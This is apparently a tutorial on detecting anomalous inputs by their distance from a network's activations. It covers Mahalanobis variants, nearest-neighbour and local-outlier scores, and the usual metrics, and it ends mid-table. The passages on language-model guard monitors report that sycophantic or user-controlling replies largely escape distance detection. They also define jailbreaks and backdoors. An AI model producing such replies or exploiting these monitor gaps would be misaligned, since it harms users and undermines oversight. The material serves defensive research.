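# Distance from the activation manifold as a detector of anomalous and out-of-distribution inputs

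## Activations, manifolds and the parts of a distance detector

Distance-based anomaly detection is a way to detect inputs unlike those a neural network normally handles. An engineer records the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on ordinary inputs. A program then flags any new input whose activations are far from the recorded ones. Most networks need some check of this kind because they have no output that means "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, labels a user's selfie as some dish.

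### What a layer computes

Each layer of a network does arithmetic on the numbers it gets from the layer before. For one input, a layer produces a fixed-length list of numbers called its activation (also called a hidden state, feature vector, representation or embedding). If the list has 4,096 numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each input therefore has a point in that space, and we can calculate the distance between two inputs from their points.

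Language models add a complication because they compute one activation per token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In the usual design, each activation depends only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's activation can carry information about the whole prompt. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) uses it to represent the prompt in three language models, all with activations of 4,096 numbers.

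Distances between raw inputs are a poor measure of how similar their content is. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) gives the example of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. A network's later layers respond to features such as whiskers and the shape of a snout, so distances between activations follow content better than distances between pixels do, at least for the kinds of content that training taught the network to tell apart.

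### How little of the space normal inputs fill

If a layer's activation consists of 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 numbers chosen at random will almost certainly not match any sentence that a person would write. Sentences vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent ways, such as topic, tone and length, and the numbers tend to change together because the layer computes them all from the same input. The manifold hypothesis, the formal version of this idea, is that data such as images and text lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. The activation manifold is the region where the activations of normal inputs lie.

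Some evidence that activations have low dimension is less reliable than it looks. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the dimension of activations in six models and got a peak of about 19 to 22, which is 1–3% of the 768 to 2,048 dimensions available. The estimates come from comparing how far each point lies from its nearest neighbours, and Schulte and Rügamer give good reasons to distrust this method. Such estimators fall far short of the true dimension when it is high. More seriously, nearly every published study finds the estimated dimension rising through the early layers, even though almost all network layers can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, and such a map cannot raise the dimension of a set. The estimators must be measuring something else, most likely how evenly the variance spreads over the different directions of the space.

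Strictly speaking, a language model's activations have dimension zero. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, so the activations form a countable set of points, and Schulte and Rügamer note that such a set has no extension. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) applied a statistical test to the vectors that four language models assign to single tokens before any further processing. For all four models, the test rejected the hypothesis that these vectors lie on a manifold, because the local dimension changes abruptly around some tokens.

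Detectors rarely fit a manifold in the mathematical sense. They fit a Gaussian distribution or a flat subspace, or they store a set of points. They rely on a weaker idea, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, that most normal data occupy a small region while anomalies may lie anywhere. A Gaussian distribution, for example, extends infinitely in both directions but has about 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. "Manifold" is best read as a name for the small region that most normal data occupy, whatever its shape.

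Even a simple region of normal inputs can have a surprising shape. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) turned 10,000 harmless prompts into vectors of 1,024 numbers and measured how far each lay from the mean. The points formed a hollow shell, with 90% of them in a narrow band of distances. Since normal inputs lie some way from the mean, an input exactly on it would be very odd, but a detector that flags only large distances would miss it.

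Classifiers also undergo neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class mean late in training. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that the network's decisions come to match those made by choosing the nearest class mean. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) places the effect after training errors have nearly vanished. Collapse should help a detector because it makes normal activations tightly clustered, but it also removes differences within a class, some of which might have helped to identify anomalous inputs.

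### From reference set to flag

The designer of a detector first chooses a layer and, for text, a token position. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for language-model applications, averages the token vectors of the second-to-last layer. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the final hidden layer of a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to flag unsafe conversations.

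The next part is the reference set, the normal inputs whose activations are the detector's only standard for what is normal. Feng and colleagues use only safe conversations. *AdaptiveGuard* uses both safe and unsafe ones, computes a mean for each group, and scores a new input by its distance to the closer mean. This design treats a well-known type of attack as in-distribution and flags only inputs that resemble neither group.

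The engineer then fits a model to the reference activations. Feng and colleagues fit a Gaussian, described by a mean and the spread along every direction, and score inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean in units of that spread. Other detectors store the reference activations and measure the distance to the nearest one, or fit a flat subspace and measure an activation's distance from it. Each method gives a new input one number, the anomaly score. The score means little by itself (Feng and colleagues typically see Mahalanobis distances between 50 and 100), so the detector needs a threshold.

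Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors, write the rule as

$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad S(x) \ge \lambda,$$

where S is the score and λ the threshold. Since the anomalies of the future are not available for tuning, λ should come from normal data. Feng and colleagues set it so that 1% of held-out normal conversations score above it. Not everyone has been so careful: Zhang and colleagues list several earlier image papers that tuned their detectors' settings on the test data, anomalies included, which makes the published results look better than they should.

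Last, the system needs a way to respond when the detector flags an input. A chat service can block the reply or send the conversation to the developer for review, and a self-driving car can hand control to the human. If a reviewer finds the flagged input harmless, the developer can add it to the reference set, and similar inputs should then score lower.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, five normal and five anomalous, and the threshold is 20.

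| Anomaly score | True kind | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | normal | no |
| 12 | normal | no |
| 13 | anomalous | no |
| 14 | normal | no |
| 17 | normal | no |
| 21 | anomalous | yes |
| 24 | normal | yes |
| 27 | anomalous | yes |
| 30 | anomalous | yes |
| 38 | anomalous | yes |

Recall is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector flags, here four out of five, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, here one out of five, or 20%. Both change with the threshold. At a threshold of 25, the detector flags no normal inputs, and recall drops to 60%.

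AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores above a randomly chosen normal one. The five anomalous and five normal inputs form 25 such pairs. The anomaly at 13 scores above two normal inputs, the one at 21 above four, and the other three above all five. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

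The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines FPR95 as the share of anomalous inputs that pass as normal when the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass. Lower is better. FPR95 equals one minus the recall at a 5% false alarm rate. With only five normal inputs, "95%" has to mean all of them, so the threshold sits just above 24. The anomalies at 13 and 21 pass, and FPR95 is 40%.

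Papers define "false positive rate" differently. Much of the work on images treats the normal class as positive, so a false positive is a missed anomaly rather than a false alarm. *OpenOOD* (2022) followed that convention, and Zhang and colleagues reversed it in the benchmark's next version. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls anomalies positive but still computes the rate at the threshold where 95% of the normal data pass. Ganguly and colleagues instead set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts and count the safe ones flagged by mistake. On the ten inputs above, their version gives 60% and the other version gives 40%. From here on, a higher score means a more unusual input, a false alarm is a flagged normal input, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass when 95% of normal inputs do. None of these measures accounts for how rare anomalies are in real traffic,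 which strongly affects how likely a flagged input is to be an anomaly.

### The inputs a detector is supposed to catch

The simplest case is an input that comes from a different source than the normal data. Researchers divide such inputs into two kinds. Under semantic shift, the content is new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an image of an airplane. Under covariate shift, the content is familiar but its style, quality or setting has changed. Most work on image detection targets only semantic shift because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a classifier should label it as one. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the system to refuse anything that differs from its training data. But *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern detectors could not flag a large share of the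 images with new content without also flagging a large share of the familiar images in a changed style.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs also vary in difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the normal data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. *COOkeD* (2025) says that near-OOD inputs differ only in content, while far-OOD inputs also differ in style. For a classifier of ten sorts of animal and vehicle, photographs of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to sort the test sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. That grouping guarantees that detectors do better on the far-OOD images there.

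Other targets involve an adversary, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines them in a glossary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified to make the model err. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as refusals.

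### Far away, unfamiliar and harmful

Using a distance detector to find harmful inputs assumes that inputs with activations far from the manifold are unfamiliar to the model, and that unfamiliar inputs are harmful. Either assumption can be wrong.

How far an input's activations lie from the manifold depends on the layer and the distance measure, and it doesn't always show whether the input came from an unfamiliar source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks requires few features that separate cats from dogs, and the activations for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. An input can also be an outlier within a familiar class. Ruff and colleagues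 mention the example of the LaPerm, a rare breed of cat.

An input can be anomalous without being harmful. An anomaly may be a faulty measurement, or it may be a cancer patient who survived far longer than expected and whom doctors would like to study. Feng and colleagues tested this with language models by translating harmless conversations into Swahili and passing them to a monitor that combined a guard model with Mahalanobis distance. The monitor flagged 98.4% of them because they were unfamiliar, while the guard model alone flagged none. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the monitor flagged 7.6%.

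Harmful replies can also have activations close to those of normal ones. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of one guard model and found that ordinary conversations fell mainly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Extremely sycophantic replies and replies in which the assistant tried to control the user fell along the same line. Adding the distance detector helped less on these than on failures off the line.

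Ganguly and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition because an attacker must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for attacks that hide a request in a code or an elaborate role-play, but much less plausible for a dangerous request in plain, polite English. The argument also doesn't apply to failures that no attacker caused. In Feng and colleagues' sycophancy test, for example, only the replies went wrong, and the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts.

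## Mahalanobis distance: fitting a Gaussian to normal activations

Normal activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so plain distance from the mean is a poor anomaly score. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by accounting for the spread in each direction.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Over the reference set both average zero, they vary independently, and their variances are 4 and 0.04. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point is then

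$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2}{4} + \frac{z_2^2}{0.04}.$$

The point (4, 0) is 4 units from the mean and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16/4 = 4. The point (0, 1) is 1 unit from the mean, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.04 = 25. The second point is more anomalous even though it is closer to the mean, because it lies five standard deviations out along its axis, compared with two for the first.

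For Gaussian data in two dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so 99% of normal points score below 9.21. A detector with that threshold flags (0, 1) and passes (4, 0). About one normal point in seven has a larger Mahalanobis distance than (4, 0), compared with about four in a million for (0, 1).

In real activations the numbers tend to rise and fall together, which tilts the cloud of normal points. The covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each number and how each pair varies jointly, and the general formula is

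$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where μ is the mean. The inverse matrix does the same job as the divisions by 4 and 0.04, but along the cloud's own axes. Most papers use the squared distance as the score, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.

In d dimensions, the squared distance is the sum of each axis's squared deviation divided by its variance. For normal data each ratio averages 1, so a typical normal point has a squared distance of about d, with a standard deviation of about √(2d). With 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance is about 1,000, give or take 45. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a distance of 64, the square root of 4,096, is ordinary. Normal points therefore lie in a hollow shell around the mean, as Ganguly and colleagues found with their harmless prompts.

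Summing over so many directions makes the score insensitive to a large deviation in just a few of them. Suppose anomalies look normal in 1,999 of 2,000 directions and lie eight standard deviations out in the last one. They would be easy to detect from that direction alone, but that deviation adds only about 64 to a sum that averages 2,000 and has a standard deviation of about 63 among normal inputs. Even if we knew the Gaussian perfectly, AUROC would be only about 0.76.

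### One Gaussian for each class

A classifier's activations form a cluster for each class, and the mean of all of them may lie in empty space between the clusters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore gave each class its own mean. All the classes share one covariance matrix, which pools the deviations of the training activations from their class means:

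$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

Here N_c is the number of training inputs in class c, and N is the number in all classes. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

Why should the activations of a class be Gaussian? The argument starts from the classifier's last step, called softmax, which computes a number w_c·z + b_c for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities. Gaussian discriminant analysis, an older method, instead assumes that each class is Gaussian and applies Bayes' rule. If β_c is the share of inputs that belong to class c, the probability of class c is proportional to the exponential of

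$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c.$$

The first term is the same for every class because they all share Σ, so it cancels when we divide by the total. The remaining terms give a softmax classifier whose logits are linear in z, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and a constant made of the last two terms.

Lee and colleagues conclude only that a softmax classifier's activations "might also follow" such Gaussians. Their caution is justified because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but so do other distributions. They also classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. This is good evidence that the class means are in the right places, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the clusters far from their centres, where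 a detector's threshold lies.

Detection depends on the term that cancels. If an activation moves at right angles to all the weight vectors, every class probability stays the same while the Mahalanobis distance grows. The distance can therefore reveal an unusual input that the classifier labels with full confidence. But training for classification does not directly constrain how activations spread in those directions, and the spread may not be Gaussian.

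### The 2018 algorithm and its results

The full method adds two refinements: it combines the scores of several layers, and it slightly alters the image before measuring. To prepare, the engineer computes class means and a shared covariance for each chosen layer, after averaging each of the layer's feature maps (grids of numbers, one per filter) down to a single number. For a new image, the program does the following at each layer:

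1. Find the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance.
2. Change every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces this distance.
3. Pass the altered image through the network and record its distance to the nearest class mean.

The final score is a weighted sum of the recorded distances. In symbols, step 2 is

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D^2_{\ell,c}(x)\big),$$

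where D²_{ℓ,c} is the squared distance to class c at layer ℓ. The change makes every image look more normal, and it helps if normal images move towards a class mean more readily than anomalous ones. Lee and colleagues support it with experiments, not a proof. The layer weights come from logistic regression on examples of normal and anomalous images, which gives unhelpful layers a weight near zero.

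The best-known test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The anomalies were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with altered pixels | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
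| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Much of the Mahalanobis method's performance came from the refinements. ODIN, a rival method that changes the pixels in a similar way but scores with softmax probabilities, reached 0.967 on the same test, better than the plain Mahalanobis score.

The refinements also need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same anomalous dataset they then tested on. Zhang and colleagues list the paper among works that tuned on test data. Lee and colleagues say they kept the tuning images separate, but their detector was still tuned on examples of the same kind of anomaly it was tested on. When they tuned on adversarial examples instead, AUROC on the house numbers fell from 0.991 to 0.955, and FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, FPR95 rose from 8.1% to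 58.1%. The results with adversarial tuning are more relevant to an engineer who doesn't know what anomalies to expect. House numbers are also an easy, far-OOD case for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

### Estimating the covariance from too few samples

For an activation of 2,048 numbers, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. The estimated matrix tends to underestimate the smallest variances, and because the distance divides by them, small errors there have large effects. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and the matrix has no inverse.

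Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew 5,000 simulated points from a Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions, fitted a mean and covariance to them, and then drew new points from the same Gaussian. The new points had clearly larger Mahalanobis distances from the fitted mean than the original points. Theory predicts this gap. The squared distances of n points in d dimensions to their own fitted Gaussian average d, while those of new points average roughly d·n/(n − d), which is about 3,300 here instead of 2,000. A threshold set on the fitting data would therefore flag nearly all new normal inputs.

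Setting the threshold on held-out normal data solves the false alarm problem, but noise in the estimate still makes nearby anomalies hard to detect. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues used 2,000 training points in 2,000 dimensions and shifted the anomalies by eight standard deviations. The AUROC was about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Sharing one covariance across classes partly solves this problem, since CIFAR-10 then provides 50,000 samples for the estimate instead of 5,000. But it assumes that all classes have the same spread, and the error this introduces can outweigh the benefit of the extra data. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as anomalies, Maciejewski and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.782 with a shared covariance, 0.859 with a separate one for each class, and 0.874 with plain Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance. With CIFAR-100 as normal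 data and house numbers as anomalies, Euclidean distance did worst (0.752) and a matrix that kept only the individual variances did best (0.859). They found no version that was best in every test.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\, m I,$$

where m is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and ρ is between 0 and 1. Raising the smallest variances towards the average makes the inverse stable. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula that estimates the best ρ from the data themselves, where "best" means the smallest expected squared error in the matrix. The less data there are per dimension, the more it tends to shrink.

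Shrinkage also makes the score less sensitive in narrow directions. In the two-dimensional example the average variance is 2.02, so with ρ = 0.1 the variances of 4 and 0.04 become 3.80 and 0.24. The points (4, 0) and (0, 1), which had squared distances of 4 and 25, now both score 4.2. The detector therefore misses an obvious anomaly if the variance of 0.04 was real, but avoids a false alarm if it was an accident of a small sample. The formula minimises error in the matrix rather than in the anomaly scores, so it doesn't determine which of these errors matters more for detection.

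### The relative distance for near-OOD inputs

Even with plenty of data, the Mahalanobis distance can miss a large deviation in a few directions because it sums over all of them. This is a particular problem for near-OOD inputs, which share most of their features with the normal data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther out than the normal ones. The remaining directions showed little difference but contributed a large part of the total distance, which made the two datasets harder to separate. The AUROC for the full distance was 0.749.

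Their solution is to fit a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to all the normal activations regardless of class. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to this background from the distance to each class:

$$\mathrm{RMD}_c(z) = D_c^2(z) - D_0^2(z),$$

and the anomaly score is again the minimum over classes. In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are nearly identical and their contributions cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the background Gaussian is much wider than each class, so the subtraction removes little. Ren and colleagues built a simulated dataset whose anomalies differed from normal points in a single direction, and AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1.

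The relative distance raised AUROC to 0.810 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and from 0.531 to 0.690 on a benchmark of DNA sequences. On the DNA task, the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 0.662 early in training but got worse as the network's accuracy improved, while the relative distance improved along with the accuracy.

Much of the gain disappears if the network was pre-trained at large scale and then fine-tuned on the normal classes. For one vision transformer, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.799 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the ordinary distance scored 0.944 and the relative distance scored 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the uninformative directions, so the subtraction has little left to correct. On the DNA task, however, the relative distance still gave a gain of 16 points after fine-tuning.

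The cancellation can also hide anomalies that deviate only in directions that don't separate the classes, because both distances grow by about the same amount and the relative score barely changes.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance instead. Across four near-OOD comparisons, this raised the average AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 0.688 to 0.798. It also improved the relative distance.

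The background Gaussian can also serve as a detector by itself. Because it needs no class labels, it is the natural choice for language-model monitors such as the one from Feng and colleagues.

### Activations of uneven length

Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the difference to the length of the activations (the norm, or the square root of the sum of squares). If the activations of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would all be nearly equal. But in the network SwinV2-B, lengths varied widely within and between classes, so the shared covariance fitted few classes well.

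As a result, the anomaly score in this network largely tracked activation length. Long activations scored high and short ones low, whether or not the image was normal, and many anomalous images had short activations. Müller and Hein also changed the lengths directly, which gives stronger evidence than the correlation alone that length affects detection. Lengthening the activations of anomalous images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

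It also explains why the Mahalanobis detector failed tests that any detector should pass. The tests came from an earlier benchmark and used 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain black or single-colour pictures. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images as normal at the usual threshold. The detector failed 5 of the 17 tests on one network, 10 on SwinV2-B and 14 on a third. Pictures with almost no variation in colour often produce small activations, which the detector treated as normal.

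The remedy, which they call Mahalanobis++, is to divide each activation by its length before fitting the Gaussians and again before scoring:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}.$$

All three networks then passed all 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of anomalous images, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. SwinV2-B improved much more than average on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset whose creators checked it by hand for images of ImageNet classes, with FPR95 falling from 58.2% to 31.3%. A less accurate vision transformer had already reached 31.3% without scaling.

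Scaling made detection worse for three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers trained with both data augmentation and regularisation, and the lengths of their activations already matched the Gaussian model's predictions. For one of the two, FPR95 rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Length did more harm than good in most networks, but scaling makes activations that differ only in length identical, so the detector can't catch an anomaly that shows up only in the length.

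Scaling helped the relative distance less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, so the simpler score did better when both used scaled activations. Even the best combination of network and detector missed 17.7% of the anomalous images.

### Predicting which networks suit the method

It would be useful to predict, from normal data alone, whether the method will work on a given network, but accuracy is a poor predictor. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many pretrained vision models and found that models more than ten points more accurate than others were often no better at detection.

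They found a better predictor by multiplying two properties of the normal activations. One is the local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. The other is how steeply the variances within classes fall from the widest direction to the narrowest, on a logarithmic scale. Networks with a low product tended to have a low FPR95. The dimension estimate comes from distances to nearest neighbours, a kind of method that Schulte and Rügamer distrust, but it can still help predict FPR95 even if it doesn't match the true dimension.

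Janiak and colleagues also made scaling adjustable by dividing each activation by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best value varied widely between networks and test sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. To choose β without example anomalies, they computed the product of the two properties for a range of values and picked the most pronounced turning point of the curve.

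This rule is not as well justified as it seems. Networks with a lower product tend to detect better, but within one network the rule may select either a maximum or a minimum of the product, depending on the shape of the curve. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not determine the best β for any single one. The benefit is also small, with FPR95 averaging 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β over twelve networks. The finding that detection performance depends heavily on the network may be more useful to an engineer, because it means a detector tested on one model needs testing again when that model is replaced.

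### Using the distances to all the classes

All the scores so far use only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that the distances to the other classes are informative too. A normal image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, while an anomalous image tends to be fairly far from all of them. Suppose two images each have a squared distance of 30 to their nearest class. The squared distances to three other classes are all 90 for the first image and all 40 for the second. The variance of the four squared distances is 675 for the first image and about 19 for the second, so the first looks more like a normal member of its class.

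Their score subtracts this variance, so that a high variance makes an input look more normal:

$$S(x) = \min_c D_c^2(\hat z) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[D_c^2(\hat z)\big],$$

where ẑ is the activation scaled to unit length and α sets the weight of the variance. The theoretical support comes from neural collapse, which in its ideal form also places all the class means equally far apart. A normal input must then have one short distance and many long ones. Kim and Yoon prove that normal inputs then have the higher variance, provided that the anomalous input doesn't point too closely towards or away from any class mean. The proof uses plain Euclidean distance, and real networks satisfy its assumptions only roughly.

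On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, FPR95 was 62.9% for the original score, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for MahaVar, so most of the improvement came from scaling. The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an AUROC of 0.599. Adding it raised AUROC by only 0.3 points in a network whose last layer had 768 numbers for 1,000 classes, compared with 1.2 points in the other two. A thousand class means can't all be equally far apart in 768 dimensions, because that arrangement needs at least 999.

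The weight α has to be chosen carefully. Kim and Yoon tuned it on a validation set that included anomalous images, and found the best values between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.2, one network's AUROC on that set fell from 0.928 to 0.893. The method also requires a reference set with several labelled classes, because it uses the variance of distances across classes, and a detector that fits one Gaussian to all normal data produces only one distance.

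## Nearest neighbours and density models

The Gaussian is a convenient but often inaccurate model of normal activations. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard test of normality on a classifier's activations, and it rejected the Gaussian for every class. Their detector doesn't assume the distribution has a particular shape. It stores the reference activations and measures how far a new activation lies from its nearest neighbours among them.

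### Distance to the k-th neighbour

To prepare, the engineer passes the reference inputs through the network, takes each activation from the second-to-last layer, divides it by its length and stores it. For a new input, the program then does the following:

1. Compute the activation and divide it by its length.
2. Measure its Euclidean distance to every stored activation.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k, as the anomaly score.

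This score is really an estimate of density. The distance r_k is the radius of the smallest ball around the new point that contains k of the N reference points. Density is the share of points in the ball divided by its volume, and in m dimensions the volume is proportional to the radius to the power m:

$$\hat p(z) \approx \frac{k}{N\,c_m\,r_k(z)^m},$$

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A large r_k therefore means a low density.

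If k is very small, one odd reference point can make an anomaly look normal, while a very large k hides the fine structure of the data. Sun and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet activations, the best k fell to 10, which is the same fraction of the stored activations as before.

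Dividing activations by their length was essential. Without it, FPR95 on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points to nearly 100%. Normal images had longer activations than anomalous ones in this network, so they tended to lie far from each other.

The method needs no fitting, but it has to store the training activations. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 2,048 four-byte numbers each, these take up about 10 gigabytes. Search was less of a problem, as scoring an image took 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 for methods that use only the network's output and 28.3 for a Mahalanobis detector. Searching just 1% of the activations added no measurable time and raised FPR95 only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

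Nearest-neighbour methods outperformed Gaussian models in the 2022 results. The table gives average FPR95 for networks with standard training and for networks with contrastive training, which pulls activations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

| Normal data | Training | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
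| ImageNet | standard | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet | contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

Some individual results reverse the average ranking. With standard training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector missed 9.2% of the house numbers and the neighbour detector missed 28.0%. Some of the gap in the averages may also come from scaling, because the original Mahalanobis method doesn't divide by length, and Müller and Hein later found that doing so helps Mahalanobis distance too. More recent figures are much closer. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) lists near-OOD AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.906 for the neighbour score and 0.898 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the neighbour score has an AUROC of 0.816 and the relative Mahalanobis distance has 0.826.

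The neighbour score also works well on text. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) tested a range of detectors on vectors from language models and found that deep-learning detectors had no advantage over simple ones such as k nearest neighbours. The quality of the vectors mattered much more than the choice of detector. Other researchers have built neighbour-based scores specifically for adversarial inputs.

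### Comparing local densities

A single distance threshold works best when all normal regions are about equally dense. Suppose the reference activations are single numbers in two clusters, a tight one at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a loose one at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. A new point at 1.0 is clearly outside the tight cluster, while a new point at 15 is inside the loose one. With k = 2, the distance to the second-nearest reference activation is 0.7 for the point at 1.0 and 1 for the point at 15, so any threshold that flags the anomaly also flags the normal point.

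The local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced in 2000, compares a point's density with the density around its neighbours. The local density of a point p is

$$\mathrm{lrd}(p) = \left[\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\max\{r_k(o),\,d(p,o)\}\right]^{-1},$$

where N_k(p) is the set of its k nearest reference points, d(p, o) is the distance to one of them, and r_k(o) is that neighbour's distance to its own k-th neighbour. Taking the larger of the two stops the density from exploding when p almost coincides with a reference point. The anomaly score is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of p:

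$$\mathrm{LOF}(p) = \frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(p)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the point is about as crowded as its neighbours.

| | Point at 1.0 | Point at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearest reference points | 0.4 and 0.3 | 14 and 16 |
| Distance to the second | 0.7 | 1 |
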